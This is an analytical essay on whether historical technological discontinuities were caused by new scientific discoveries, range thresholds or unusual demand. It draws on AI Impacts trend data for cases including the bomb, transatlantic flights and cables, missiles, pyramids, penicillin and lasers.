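People who think that new science causes jumps can accept nearly all of this, because they only have to claim that some discoveries cause jumps and that the conditions for one can be known in advance. A discovery may cause a jump only if it gives access to something far beyond the range of existing technology, and if the advantage is large enough to survive a crude first design. Pulsars, the expansion of the universe and the top quark never met these conditions, so it makes little sense to count them as evidence against this view.

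This is a good reply to someone who argues from the count of 70 alone. Many of the 70 discoveries were about stars or particles that nobody could use, and including them makes the rate at which discoveries cause jumps look lower than it is for the usable ones. Grace had a similar impression of inventions, that how important an innovation sounds is only loosely related to whether it caused a jump. Discoveries are put on timelines because they are important, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be likely causes of jumps.

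The reply also fits the bomb better than coincidence does. The difference between nuclear and chemical energy explains why fission caused such an enormous jump, which coincidence alone would not. The reply is less convincing for superconductors because, without an accepted theory of the copper oxides, nobody could have predicted that this discovery would cause a jump and others would not.

But the conditions came from studying the bomb, and it is easy to describe a single success in a way that fits nothing else. To show that the conditions do more than describe the bomb, someone would have to write them down, apply them to discoveries chosen without regard to what followed, and find that those meeting them usually caused jumps. If a defender added a new condition each time a promising discovery failed to cause a jump, no evidence could count against the theory.

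Even a fair test might not answer the question. Grace notes that new forms of energy are rare in human history. If a jump like the one in 1945 needs a new form of energy, or something equally unusual, the opportunity may come once in several centuries, and historians will never have enough cases to measure how often it leads to a jump.

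## The case for thresholds, effort and demand as the causes

Eight of Grace's ten large jumps needed no recent discovery about nature. They used materials and effects that people had known about for decades, and in some cases for thousands of years. If most large jumps happen this way, their usual causes must be something else. One candidate is a threshold, a level that a technology has to reach on one dimension, such as range, before progress on another, such as speed, counts. Other candidates are unusual effort and demand for something that engineers could have built earlier if anyone had wanted it.

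The eight events sort roughly as follows, though the choice of a main cause is a judgement in every case:

| Event | Apparent main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | a king's wish for a monument | large-scale building in stone |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | one engineer's ambition | iron hulls |
| First transatlantic cable, 1858 | distance threshold | a persistent backer |
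| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | a much better cable | a theory of signals in long cables |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | unusual wartime demand | willingness to sacrifice accuracy |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | distance threshold | wartime aircraft and a cash prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | heavy demand at one site | a theory of bridge decks |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | distance threshold | the arms race |

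All three threshold cases are Atlantic crossings. AI Impacts tracked three separate trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so thresholds probably look more common in its results than they would in a broader collection. Counting the four crossings on the list as one case would cut the list from ten entries to seven, two of which would be due to new science.

### Aircraft and the width of the Atlantic

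The Atlantic is wide and has few places to stop. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, points out that both shores also had large economies, so any vehicle that could cross safely without stopping was likely to make money.

The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, or 26 knots. The fastest liners averaged about the same speed in 1909. Grace works out that if the Wrights' machine had crossed the ocean at top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. But the first aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years, aircraft got faster without affecting the transatlantic record. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots.

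The jump of 351 years built up during that wait. The published figures imply that liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year, which allows a rough breakdown:

- speed gained by aircraft, 1903 to 1919: 80 knots in 16 years, or 5 knots a year
- value of one year's gain at the liners' rate: 5 / 0.22 ≈ 22.5 years of progress
- lead added by each year of waiting: 22.5 − 1 = 21.5 years
- lead after 16 years: 6 + 16 × 21.5 ≈ 350 years

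If aircraft could have crossed from the start, the record would have risen by about 5 knots a year from 1903. One or two of the early flights might have counted as small discontinuities, but after that the researchers would have adopted the steeper trend. The same aircraft would then have changed the growth rate without causing a large jump.

Airspeed records, another of the project's trends, support this. They have no range requirement, and AI Impacts found only one discontinuity in them between 1903 and 1976, a jump in 1956 worth 19 years of progress. Aircraft were improving fairly steadily in 1919, and the large jump appeared only in the record for crossing an ocean.

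Crossing in stages did not avoid the threshold. Another crew did so a few weeks before Alcock and Brown, but the trip took more than ten days, slower than a liner. Effort mattered more to the date. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for a non-stop crossing, and several teams prepared to compete for it as soon as the war ended. Each additional year of delay would have made this jump about 21 years larger, whereas a delay of fifty years would hardly have changed the size of the jump in explosives.

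### A missile that had to be fast

An aircraft can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile can't, because its engines burn only at the beginning and it coasts for the rest of the flight like a thrown ball. How far it goes depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. For a launch at 45 degrees, and ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the horizontal speed v needed to cover a distance R is:

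v = √(g × R / 2)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The shortest route across the Atlantic is about 2,600 kilometres, which gives a speed of about 3,600 metres per second, or 7,000 knots. The previous record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic was 288 knots, set by an airliner, the Lockheed Constellation. Any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic therefore had to travel about 24 times as fast as the previous record.

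AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) makes the same point by working out how slow the first missile would have had to be to avoid a large jump. To be less than a hundred years ahead of the trend, it would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. The researchers' best guess for the speed of the Soviet R-7 of 1957 was around 10,000 knots. They were unsure of that figure, but any speed sufficient for the crossing gives a large discontinuity.

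Grace adds that the physics alone did not make a jump unavoidable. If aircraft had reached several thousand knots first, a missile at the same speed would not have been a jump. The jump happened because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and could not cross the ocean until they were already much faster.

She concludes that someone following both trends could have forecast the jump. By the same formula, a rocket with a range of 300 kilometres, roughly that of the V-2s that Germany fired at London in 1944, has a horizontal speed of about 2,400 knots, eight times the speed of the Constellation. A forecaster in 1945 could therefore have calculated the minimum size of the jump with school physics. The date would have been harder to predict, since it depended on how much governments would pay for longer range. But this forecast is made with hindsight, and a fair test would also include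 fast technologies that never gained enough range.

### Objects that somebody wanted to be enormous

No such simple mechanism explains the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern* or the Paris Gun. In the data Grace used, the height of the tallest structures rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years. Djoser's pyramid then reached 62.5 metres. Within about a century, four more pyramids set new records, the last at 146.5 metres.

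Djoser's architect, Imhotep, stacked flat-topped tombs called mastabas in six steps, according to World History Encyclopedia. This was a new way to build, and it needed a state that could organise a great deal of labour, but it didn't need a newly discovered phenomenon. After the burst of pyramid building that followed, nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The Egyptians had shown that such heights were possible, so the long pause suggests that for most of history the height record depended mainly on whether anyone was willing to commit the money and labour.

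Iron made it possible to build the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) reports that the longest wooden warships, at about 335 feet, strained until their seams opened, whereas the *Great Eastern* was 692 feet long. The largest jump in tonnage in the Royal Navy's series, equal to 77 years of progress, came in 1860 with HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two armoured warships with an iron hull.

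But iron does not explain why Brunel built a ship so much larger than the *Warrior*. He may have been trying to reach another threshold of range. According to New Histories (2010), he wanted a ship that could go round the world without stopping for fuel. A larger ship can go further without refuelling, because one twice as long, wide and deep holds eight times as much coal but meets only about four times as much resistance from the water. His ship had room for 4,000 passengers and enough coal to reach Australia.

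The *Great Eastern* never attracted enough passengers. Its owners put it on the Atlantic instead, where its first American venture earned $120,000 against an expected $700,000. Nobody built a longer ship for 41 years or exceeded its gross tonnage for 43. If Brunel had simply been the first to build a ship that size once it became worthwhile, competitors would probably have followed much sooner. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere suggests that the ship is an example of how one person who explores, or ignores economic incentives, can cause a fair-sized jump. AI Impacts attributes the jump to a mixture of innovation and poor financial decisions.

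The Paris Gun was also impractical by ordinary standards. According to Darling's *Paris Gun*, it threw a 94-kilogram shell up to 130 kilometres. The barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace thinks the Germans may have accepted these faults because they wanted to frighten Parisians more than to destroy particular targets. If so, armies could probably have built such a gun some time earlier but had no reason to.

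The size of this jump is less certain than that of the others. The Paris Gun's shells reached 42,300 metres. Grace gives the previous altitude record as about one mile, set by another German gun, which would make the jump a factor of about 25. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) includes a balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803, which would make it a factor of six at most. The height was also a by-product of the gun's range, because a shell has to go very high to land 75 miles away.

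In his AI Impacts post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) leaves many records for ships and buildings out of his account of major advances. He thinks those records happened mainly because someone had the means and the desire to build something large when suitable materials and methods already existed.

### Metrics that few people try to raise

These cases suggest that jumps may be more common in quantities that few people are trying to maximise. AI Impacts sorted its metrics into three types, which allows a rough test of this idea. A feature is desirable but far from the whole purpose of the activity, such as the size of a ship. A performance metric is close to the purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day. A value metric also accounts for cost.

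| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The 22 trends that were not product features averaged 0.7 discontinuities each. Grace's suggestion that progress is smoother where people search hardest for small improvements would explain the difference. If hardly anyone is trying to improve a metric, what is technically possible can move far ahead of the record until somebody like Brunel has a reason to close the gap.

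The history of Atlantic liners fits this explanation. From 1841 to 1909 shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. They broke the record often, and only one ship, the *Oregon* in 1884, was ten or more years ahead of the trend. After 1919, aircraft makers seem to have cared less about the Atlantic record than shipping companies had, and four record flights were between 19 and 25 years ahead. AI Impacts considers this weak support for the idea that neglected metrics jump more. It is weak because aircraft were also newer than steamships and were improving faster.

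The contrast between 4.6 and 0.7 also has problems. Two measures of warship size contributed 17 of the 73 discontinuities in product features. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* finds five to eight discontinuities in each of four overlapping height records, which are presumably also counted as product features. If so, ships and tall structures account for 37 to 49 of the 73, and the same pyramids appear several times in the height records. Most of the discontinuities were not robust. Grace points out that features may be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find. There were only three value metrics, all hard to measure, and none had a discontinuity.

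The technical features are also a poor sample of how physics behaves. Four of their eight discontinuities came from superconducting temperature, and the other seven trends averaged about 0.6 discontinuities each.

### The cables and the bridge

The transatlantic telegraph is harder to classify. It depended on a discovery in basic science, Hans Christian Ørsted's finding in 1820 that an electric current deflects a compass needle. But companies had been running telegraphs on land since the late 1830s, and these were already far faster than a ship. The companies still lacked a working cable across the ocean.

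The first cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, or roughly six words an hour. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The jump of 2,085 years therefore applies only to short messages, and the researchers chose the 140-character length somewhat arbitrarily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* acknowledges that the metric is narrow. The metric excludes land-only methods, such as semaphore towers, and the researchers expected this exclusion to make a jump more likely. They found no discontinuity from 1840 to 2015 when they tracked how much information any technology could carry and how far.

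Theory contributed more to the cable of 1866. In the 1850s the physicist William Thomson calculated that the time a signal takes to build up in a long cable grows with the square of the cable's length, so doubling the length quadruples the delay. A thicker copper core reduces the delay. The team behind the first cable disagreed about how signals travel over such distances, and Korzekwa says this dispute eventually led to the cable's failure. The 1866 cable had a thicker core and carried about eight words a minute, some eighty times as many as the first.

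Lack of money delayed the cable. After the failure of 1858 the public lost confidence, and Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind all the attempts, could not raise enough capital until 1864. An attempt in 1865 ended when the cable snapped after more than a thousand miles. Grace suspects that Field brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years but had little effect on the size of either jump.

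The George Washington Bridge is a case where a new theory coincided with strong demand. Its main span, at 3,501 feet, was about twice as long as any earlier suspension bridge's. Structure's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes public pressure for more roads and bridges as car ownership spread. The approved design had towers close to each shore, so the width of the river largely determined the span. A bridge that reached only partway across would have been useless, so the site also set a kind of threshold.

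Most long suspension bridges of the time had stiffening trusses, and their spans were typically about 60 times the thickness of the deck. This bridge's ratio was about 350. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on deflection theory for such a thin deck. Grace calls the theory new, but the Austrian engineer Josef Melan had published it in 1888. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) puts the bridge 132 years ahead of trend. The history of spans follows neither a straight line nor an exponential, and the size of the jump depends on which earlier period the new span is compared with.

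The number of jumps credited to science therefore depends on how old a discovery can be and still count as a cause, and on what kind of knowledge counts. Ørsted's finding came 38 and 46 years before the two cables. Thomson's theory came about a decade before the second cable, and Melan's came 43 years before the bridge.

| Longest time allowed between knowledge and jump | Jumps credited to basic science | Jumps credited if engineering theories also count |
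|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 20 years | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 40 years | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 50 years | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Without a time limit, science would also get partial credit for the gun and the missile because of Isaac Newton's mechanics. The claim that discoveries cause jumps would then be nearly impossible to refute, and it wouldn't help a forecaster. Newton's laws were necessary for the R-7, but they had been available for 270 years, so they don't explain why the record jumped in 1957. A ten-year limit is strict, but it keeps the claim distinct from the much safer one that modern technology depends on science.

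### Patterns in major advances

Korzekwa looks at the surrounding history instead of a single cause. While working on the project's case studies, he noticed four regularities in how important new capabilities arrive. These are impressions he has not tested statistically, and he gives a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one is mostly wrong. Most of his examples began as candidates for jumps, so they aren't a fair sample of technology.

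The first version of a technology is almost always bad. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first transatlantic cable failed within weeks, and Alcock and Brown crash-landed in Ireland. Korzekwa explains this by the compromises that designers make. To get a bomber across an ocean, they had to put range first, even when that sacrificed its ability to carry bombs. A bad first version can still produce an enormous jump in the record, because the record doesn't measure what the designers gave up. He names the first nuclear weapon as the clearest exception to the pattern of bad first versions.

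Progress then tends to speed up. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic. Steamships doubled it in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled it twice in less than 40. A new method has many easy improvements left, and people learn what to improve by using it. Korzekwa is less sure of this pattern, because computer hardware has improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology. Where the pattern holds, the new technology improves faster than the one it will replace, as the threshold mechanism requires.

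Major advances also tend to follow a period of rapid or accelerating progress. The telegraph and the aeroplane both first crossed the Atlantic during a century or so in which steamships cut the crossing time by a factor of four. Korzekwa often found that, because of such earlier progress, the jump was much smaller than he had expected. The pattern may show only that technology in general accelerated between 1700 and 1950. Or the same demand may drive both the minor advances and the major one, as war does with explosives. That would support the view that demand matters.

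Finally, experts usually disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. Scientists on the Manhattan Project gave widely varying estimates of the bomb's power, and some expected it to fail completely. One exception may be the teams competing to fly the Atlantic, who seem to have had no major disagreements. Korzekwa thinks the experts mostly agreed on the outline of the problem and knew which questions were open. If he is right, what people don't know just before an advance is usually how a known phenomenon will behave in a particular device, and they find out by building the device.

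### How discoveries and thresholds combine

A threshold can't produce a large jump unless another technology is improving quickly beyond it, and that technology has to come from somewhere. Aircraft, telegraphs and rockets all work by different principles, in Arthur's sense, from ships. AI Impacts describes the 1919 flight as a fairly fundamental change in how people crossed the ocean, and takes it as support for the idea that jumps go with fundamental technological progress. Someone who thinks science is important can accept every threshold in this section and still argue that discoveries supply the principles, often long before the jump.

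A recent discovery can also create demand for a technology. Soviet engineers designed the R-7 to carry a thermonuclear warhead. Early missiles were so inaccurate that, with ordinary explosives, they would have been almost useless against a target on another continent. The discovery of fission, 19 years earlier, therefore helped make such a fast missile worth paying for, even though it added nothing to the missile's speed.

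The two jumps that followed new physics also involved thresholds: critical mass for the bomb and the boiling point of nitrogen for the superconductor. But these thresholds contributed much less than range did in 1919. Critical mass mainly affected how many steps the improvement in explosives took, and the boiling point of nitrogen affected only how useful the new superconductor was.

Jumps caused by thresholds should also be easier to predict than jumps caused by discoveries. In 1945 anyone could see that rockets were much faster than aircraft and fell short only in range. But a forecaster in 1937 could not have learned from studying explosives that uranium nuclei could split.

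## What other discoveries did to measured trends

Grace and her colleagues looked for a jump in technology from penicillin and could not find one. If a major discovery were enough to cause a jump, penicillin should have caused one. It cured infections that had killed people throughout history, and American factories went from making almost none of it to making millions of doses in about two years.

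### Penicillin and syphilis

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but its first recipient did not get it until February 1941. In March 1942 one American woman with a streptococcal infection received half of all the penicillin the United States had produced. By June there was enough for ten people. By the spring of 1944 the country had 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy.

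Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, explains that the researchers chose syphilis because penicillin cures it and people considered the drug an important advance against it. The disease was also common. Cleveland Clinic's *Syphilis 100 years later* estimates that about one in ten Americans had it in the 1930s and that almost half a million caught it each year. AI Impacts looked at four measures:

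| Measure | What happened | Largest departure from the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Reported US cases, from 1941 | fell by about 80% in fifteen years | 4 years of progress, in 1944 |
| US deaths, 1916 to 2015 | fell by about 98% in the middle of the century | 5 years of progress, around 1940 |
| Cure rate among patients who finished treatment | no clear improvement | none found |
| Cost to the patient in time, pain and danger | fell a great deal | no figures, but probably not a large discontinuity |

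The timing of the fall in deaths is hard to explain by penicillin. Deaths fell most steeply relative to the trend two years before there was enough American penicillin to treat ten patients. The only other cause the researchers knew of was a national campaign of testing, treatment and education that Surgeon General Thomas Parran launched in 1938. The researchers found the timing strange and thought they might have misunderstood something.

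The case numbers are less informative. They start in 1941, only three years before mass production, and penicillin may already have affected the figure for 1943. Case numbers also depend on behaviour. According to Epocrates, Beheshti and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the United States would have had 81 per cent fewer syphilis cases between 1996 and 2008 without combination drugs for HIV. Those drugs kept people alive for longer, and some people took more risks once HIV was less deadly. Penicillin was no less effective in 2022 than in the 1950s, but Truveta, a health-data company, cites a government estimate that syphilis cases in 2022 were at their highest since that decade.

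There was also already an unusually good treatment for syphilis before penicillin. Until 1910, doctors usually treated the disease with mercury, which they rubbed into the skin or made patients inhale, sometimes for years. Mercury killed many patients and may not have helped the others. Paul Ehrlich's arsenic compound Salvarsan, known as the "magic bullet", replaced it that year. Less dangerous versions followed, and doctors later combined them with bismuth.

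AI Impacts took its cure rates for syphilis from a 1962 review by R. R. Willcox. More than 90 per cent of patients who completed the arsenic and bismuth treatment were free of the disease afterwards. With early penicillin, 85 per cent had a negative blood test after eleven months, and from May 1944 the figure was 60 per cent. AI Impacts did not check whether the figures for the two treatments use the same definition of success. Cleveland Clinic, however, says the arsenic drugs probably did not cure syphilis. Even so, these figures give no sign of a leap in cure rates.

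The great improvement was in how many patients finished. The arsenic treatment took about a year, with many injections and dangerous side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin took about eight days, and almost everyone could complete the course. Grace thought that if one counted everybody who was offered treatment, penicillin might be worth at least thirty years of progress and perhaps much more, but she had no data to check this. A rough calculation points the same way:

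- cured by arsenic and bismuth: 25% × 90% ≈ 22.5% of patients
- cured by penicillin: 60% to 85%
- earlier progress, if the share cured rose evenly from zero in 1910 to 22.5% in 1943: about 0.68 percentage points a year
- size of the jump: from (60 − 22.5) / 0.68 ≈ 55 years to (85 − 22.5) / 0.68 ≈ 92 years

The weakest assumption here is that the rise was even, since Salvarsan probably brought much of the earlier gain at once. AI Impacts tentatively guesses that penicillin was not a large discontinuity in the overall cost of treatment, because Salvarsan, the drug it replaced, had also been a huge improvement only about thirty years before. Penicillin may well have caused a moderate jump in the share of patients cured, but nobody kept the records needed to measure it.

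### Would infected wounds show a jump?

Deaths from infected wounds, which AI Impacts did not measure, might have been a fairer measure of penicillin's effect. But there too penicillin competed with an earlier treatment, because doctors had been using sulphonamides, the first widely effective antibacterial drugs, since the mid-1930s.

How far ahead of the trend penicillin was would depend on how fast deaths from infected wounds were already falling. If the chance of dying from an infected wound had been halving every twenty years, penicillin would have had to cut it immediately by about 30 per cent to be ten years ahead of the trend, and by about 97 per cent to be a hundred years ahead. The smaller cut is easy to believe, but the larger one would mean that almost nobody with an infected wound still died.

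The trend before penicillin would also be hard to find. Armies treat most of their wounded during wars, so a series might have one cluster of figures from 1914 to 1918 and another from the early 1940s. The difference between them would include the effects of blood transfusion, faster evacuation and sulphonamides. A better measure would be the yearly death rate among patients with one kind of infection in the same hospitals, before and after penicillin arrived. This would also remove the effect of the shortage, which spread the population's benefit from the drug over several years.

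Penicillin is an imperfect test of basic science, because it did not clearly change scientists' beliefs about what exists in nature. Grace notes that people had seen mould stop bacterial infections many times before but had apparently not followed it up. She and her colleagues also looked into the Haber process and did not think it involved much discontinuity, though she gave no figures.

### Argon flashes and lasers

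The history of intense light is a better test because it includes the laser, which Scientific American's *Extreme Light* describes as a combination of mirrors and quantum mechanics. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* tracks how much power the most intense artificial light source delivers per square centimetre.

For most of history that source was sunlight focused by a lens or mirror. No lens can make sunlight more intense than it is at the surface of the Sun, and the practical limit is about half of that. Other sources produced light from hot material, first burning magnesium and later gas heated by an electric current. By 1936 a mercury arc lamp could produce about 13,200 watts per square centimetre.

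In 1943 scientists on the Manhattan Project needed very bright, very short flashes to photograph the explosions that would compress plutonium in a bomb. They surrounded a high explosive with argon gas. The shock wave stripped electrons from the argon atoms, and the gas gave off ultraviolet light as the electrons returned. The argon absorbed this light and heated to about 25,000 K, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 K for earlier lamps and explosives. The flash produced about 600,000 watts per square centimetre.

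The jump can be calculated in doublings, as with explosives:

- from a burning glass of 424 BC (1.5 watts, just enough to light a fire) to 1936: log₂(13,200 / 1.5) ≈ 13.1 doublings in about 2,360 years, or one every 180 years
- from 1936 to 1943: log₂(600,000 / 13,200) ≈ 5.5 doublings
- size of the jump: 5.5 × 180 − 7 ≈ 980 years

AI Impacts puts it at roughly 1,000 years. Grace did not consider it robust, because the earlier trend consists of a few points spread over more than two thousand years. The mercury lamp would itself have been a large discontinuity if arc lamps had not improved gradually since 1808, and the researchers did not study those improvements closely. A reader of the forum post *AI Impacts historic trends in technological progress* also objected to magnesium's place in the series. Magnesium burns at about 3,370 K, so its light is only about a ninth as intense as light at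 the Sun's surface, and sunlight focused by a good magnifying glass would already have been more intense.

This jump did not come from new physics. The argon flash made light in the same way as older sources, by putting a lot of energy into a material until it glowed. The use of an explosion to do this was new. AI Impacts could not tell whether nobody had thought of this before or nobody had wanted a brighter flash enough to use explosives.

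In a laser, light passing through a specially prepared material triggers its atoms to give off more light of the same kind, all in step, so the beam can become extremely intense without the material becoming extremely hot. Einstein described the basic process in 1917. Charles Townes, one of the scientists behind the laser, later asked why nobody had invented it by about 1930, when physicists already understood everything they needed. Theodore Maiman built the first one in 1960. A leading journal rejected his report because an editor thought it added little to earlier work, and the laser became known as a solution in search of a problem.

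AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years from lasers, despite their large gains in intensity. By 2008 an American laser had reached 2 × 10²² watts per square centimetre, about 30,000 trillion times the intensity of an argon flash (*Power record falls as laser emits 300 TW*, 2008). By comparison, the gap between nuclear and chemical energy is a factor of only several million.

One reason is that the first lasers used very little of this potential. Over the next fifteen years, the record intensity doubled about every four months on average, so most of the gain came from later lasers.

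The other reason is how the researchers measured past progress. After the argon flash, they adopted a new, steeper trend that started with the lamp of 1936. Light had doubled in intensity 5.5 times in the seven years between the lamp and the flash, or once every fifteen months. At that pace, it would double another 13 times by 1960, so a laser 10,000 times as intense as an argon flash would only have matched the trend. A laser only ten times as intense as the flash would have been nearly 600 years ahead of the trend since 424 BC.

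The steeper trend is hard to defend here. AI Impacts itself finds that light sources that work by heat hardly improved in the sixty years after the argon flash, so the record would probably not have changed without lasers. People who think new science causes jumps can reasonably count the laser as a jump that the method hid. But the physics was already 43 years old when the laser arrived, so a forecaster could not have used the discovery to predict when the jump would come.

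The change in the growth rate is much clearer than either jump. Light intensity grew by about 0.4 per cent a year up to 1943 and by about 90 per cent a year from then to 2008. (AI Impacts' page on light gives 190 per cent, but its figures imply that intensity multiplied by 1.9 each year, which is growth of 90 per cent.) Lasers account for nearly all of the growth after 1943.

Lasers also changed telecommunications by sending signals through optical fibres. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in fibre capacity, measured as data multiplied by distance, between 1975 and 2000. It also found none in the total capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018, although the cables changed from copper to fibre around 1980. Telephone companies had been working hard to raise capacity before fibres arrived, whereas almost nobody had been trying to raise peak light intensity. The same invention may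 therefore cause a jump in a neglected metric but not in one that a whole industry is trying to improve.

### Slow light and particle accelerators

A pulse of light travels more slowly through matter than through empty space, and the group index is the number of times slower. In the project's data the highest value was 2.4 in 1962 and 165 in 1994. Physicists then learned to use lasers to make atoms slow light of a particular colour instead of absorbing it. This raised the record to 3,000 in 1995 and to about 17.6 million in 1999, when light moved through a cloud of extremely cold atoms at 17 metres per second.

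AI Impacts puts these advances 22 and 37 years ahead of the trend. The second multiplied the record by almost 6,000 but counts as a modest jump, because the index had already been growing by more than 20 per cent a year. Neither jump is robust, because there are so few earlier measurements. The 1999 cloud was a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had first produced in a gas only four years earlier, so this is one of the few discontinuities in the collection that used a very recent discovery. But the group index, like the record temperature for superconductors, measures a laboratory achievement, and a higher value was not immediately useful to anyone outside the field.

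Particle accelerators are closely tied to basic physics, and their performance has improved smoothly. The researchers tracked the energy of the particles, the energy available when two particles collide, and the Lorentz factor, which is the ratio of a particle's total energy to its energy at rest. They found no discontinuity of ten years or more in any of the three. Accelerator builders changed their methods several times during the twentieth century, most notably when they began to collide two beams head-on instead of firing one at a fixed target, and these changes kept the trend going.

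### Trends in physics and trends in products

Grace noticed that the eight trends related to basic physics were not especially jumpy, despite finding it intuitive that measures close to physics would be the jumpiest. The speed of a car, for example, depends on its fuel, engine, tyres and shape, so a leap in one of these has a limited effect on speed. The energy in a kilogram of fuel depends on much less, so a single leap could change it more. Product trends had, on average, around four times as many discontinuities as technical trends.

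This is evidence against the view that closeness to new science makes a trend jump, but it is weaker than it first appears. Ships and tall structures account for much of the difference. By AI Impacts' totals, 15 of the 22 product trends had at least one discontinuity, compared with 4 of the 8 technical trends. If trends in both groups were equally likely to have one, 4 or fewer of the technical trends would have one about 31 per cent of the time by chance.

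The eight trends also cover only five subjects, judging by the published results for each:

| Subject | Trends | Discontinuities | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive power by weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Superconducting temperature | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Light intensity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slowing of light | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Particle accelerators | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The three accelerator trends describe the same machines, so their smoothness is closer to one observation than to three. When the trends are grouped by subject, physics no longer looks unusually smooth. Two of the five physics subjects (40 per cent) had a large robust discontinuity, compared with seven of the project's other sixteen subjects (44 per cent). With numbers this small, reclassifying a single jump could reverse the order. Counting the argon flash as robust would raise the physics share to 60 per cent, while putting the 1987 superconductor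 jump below a hundred years would lower it to 20 per cent.

The results do not support the idea that physics makes technology jumpier, though they do not show that it makes technology smoother either. Both of the large robust jumps in the table followed new physics, so discoveries may still be the usual cause of jumps within this group, but two cases are too few to tell.

### Whether discoveries change the rate more than the level

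The laser suggests a weaker claim, that discoveries mainly make technologies improve faster from then on. Jumps and changes of rate do often occur together. Of the 15 trends where Grace saw a sharp change of rate, 14 also had a discontinuity, compared with 20 of all 38 trends. If discontinuities and changes of rate were unrelated, the chance of finding a discontinuity in at least 14 of those 15 trends would be about 1 in 22,000.

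Much of this link is arithmetic, though. Suppose a metric starts to improve k times as fast as before, without any leap, and the next record comes after g years. The new record is then ahead of the old trend by:

D = (k − 1) × g

If progress becomes eleven times as fast and the next record comes a year later, the formula gives a discontinuity of ten years. Light intensity doubled every 180 years before the war and about every thirteen months after it, roughly 170 times as fast. Steady progress at the new rate would therefore look like a large discontinuity after a year. Grace thought that the change of rate was often the more basic event and the jump was only its beginning, as with the Pyramid of Djoser and the four taller pyramids that followed.

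Grace gives jet-propelled cars as an example of a trend that sped up with hardly any jump. The first turbojet cars beat piston-engined cars by a small margin and then kept improving, and the land speed record began to rise about 91 times as fast as before. But the records came very close together. At the new rate, if two records were a month apart, the second would be only 7.5 years ahead of the old trend.

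Whether the jet cars count as a jump depends on how the earlier trend is drawn. With one straight line for all the records, no car was ten years ahead of the trend. With several shorter lines, AI Impacts finds discontinuities of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The first two came from the third and fourth turbojet records, not from the first turbojet car, so a forecaster watching only for jumps would have missed the new technology's arrival.

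These are the changes of rate for which the project gives figures:

| Metric | What changed | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | printing press | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years |
| Longest bridge span, from about 1826 | suspension bridges | 0.25 feet a year | 35 feet a year |
| Light intensity, from about 1943 | argon flashes, then lasers | 0.4% a year | 90% a year |
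| Airspeed, from 1956 | supersonic jets | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed, from the 1960s | jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Superconducting temperature, from 1987 | copper oxides | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year |

Some of these turning points are uncertain. The researchers saw no clear turning point for bridges, and the bridge and book figures are both averages over centuries with few records.

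Only the copper oxides followed a discovery about nature made less than ten years earlier. The printing press, the suspension bridge and the jet car were inventions based on familiar physics. The weaker claim has much the same problem as the stronger one, because most of the technologies that began to improve faster did so without a new discovery. The laser is the best case for the weaker claim, because lasers kept raising the record for light intensity for almost fifty years. The faster progress in superconductors had mostly stopped by 1993.

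## How long science takes to reach technology

A discovery is more likely to cause a jump if people can exploit it quickly. While they work on it, the older technology keeps improving and closes part of the gap. Suppose the discovery makes possible a device A times as good as the best one of the day, the older technology improves by a fraction g each year, and the device takes T years to arrive. By the formula for an exponential trend, the jump is then:

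D = log(A) / log(1 + g) − T

If the older technology improves by 2 per cent a year, a tenfold advantage equals 116 years of progress. A seven-year delay would reduce the jump to 109 years, which is still large, and a 20-year delay would reduce it to 96, just below the threshold for a large jump. In a field that improves by 7 per cent a year, the same advantage equals only 34 years of progress, and a 30-year delay would leave a jump of four years.

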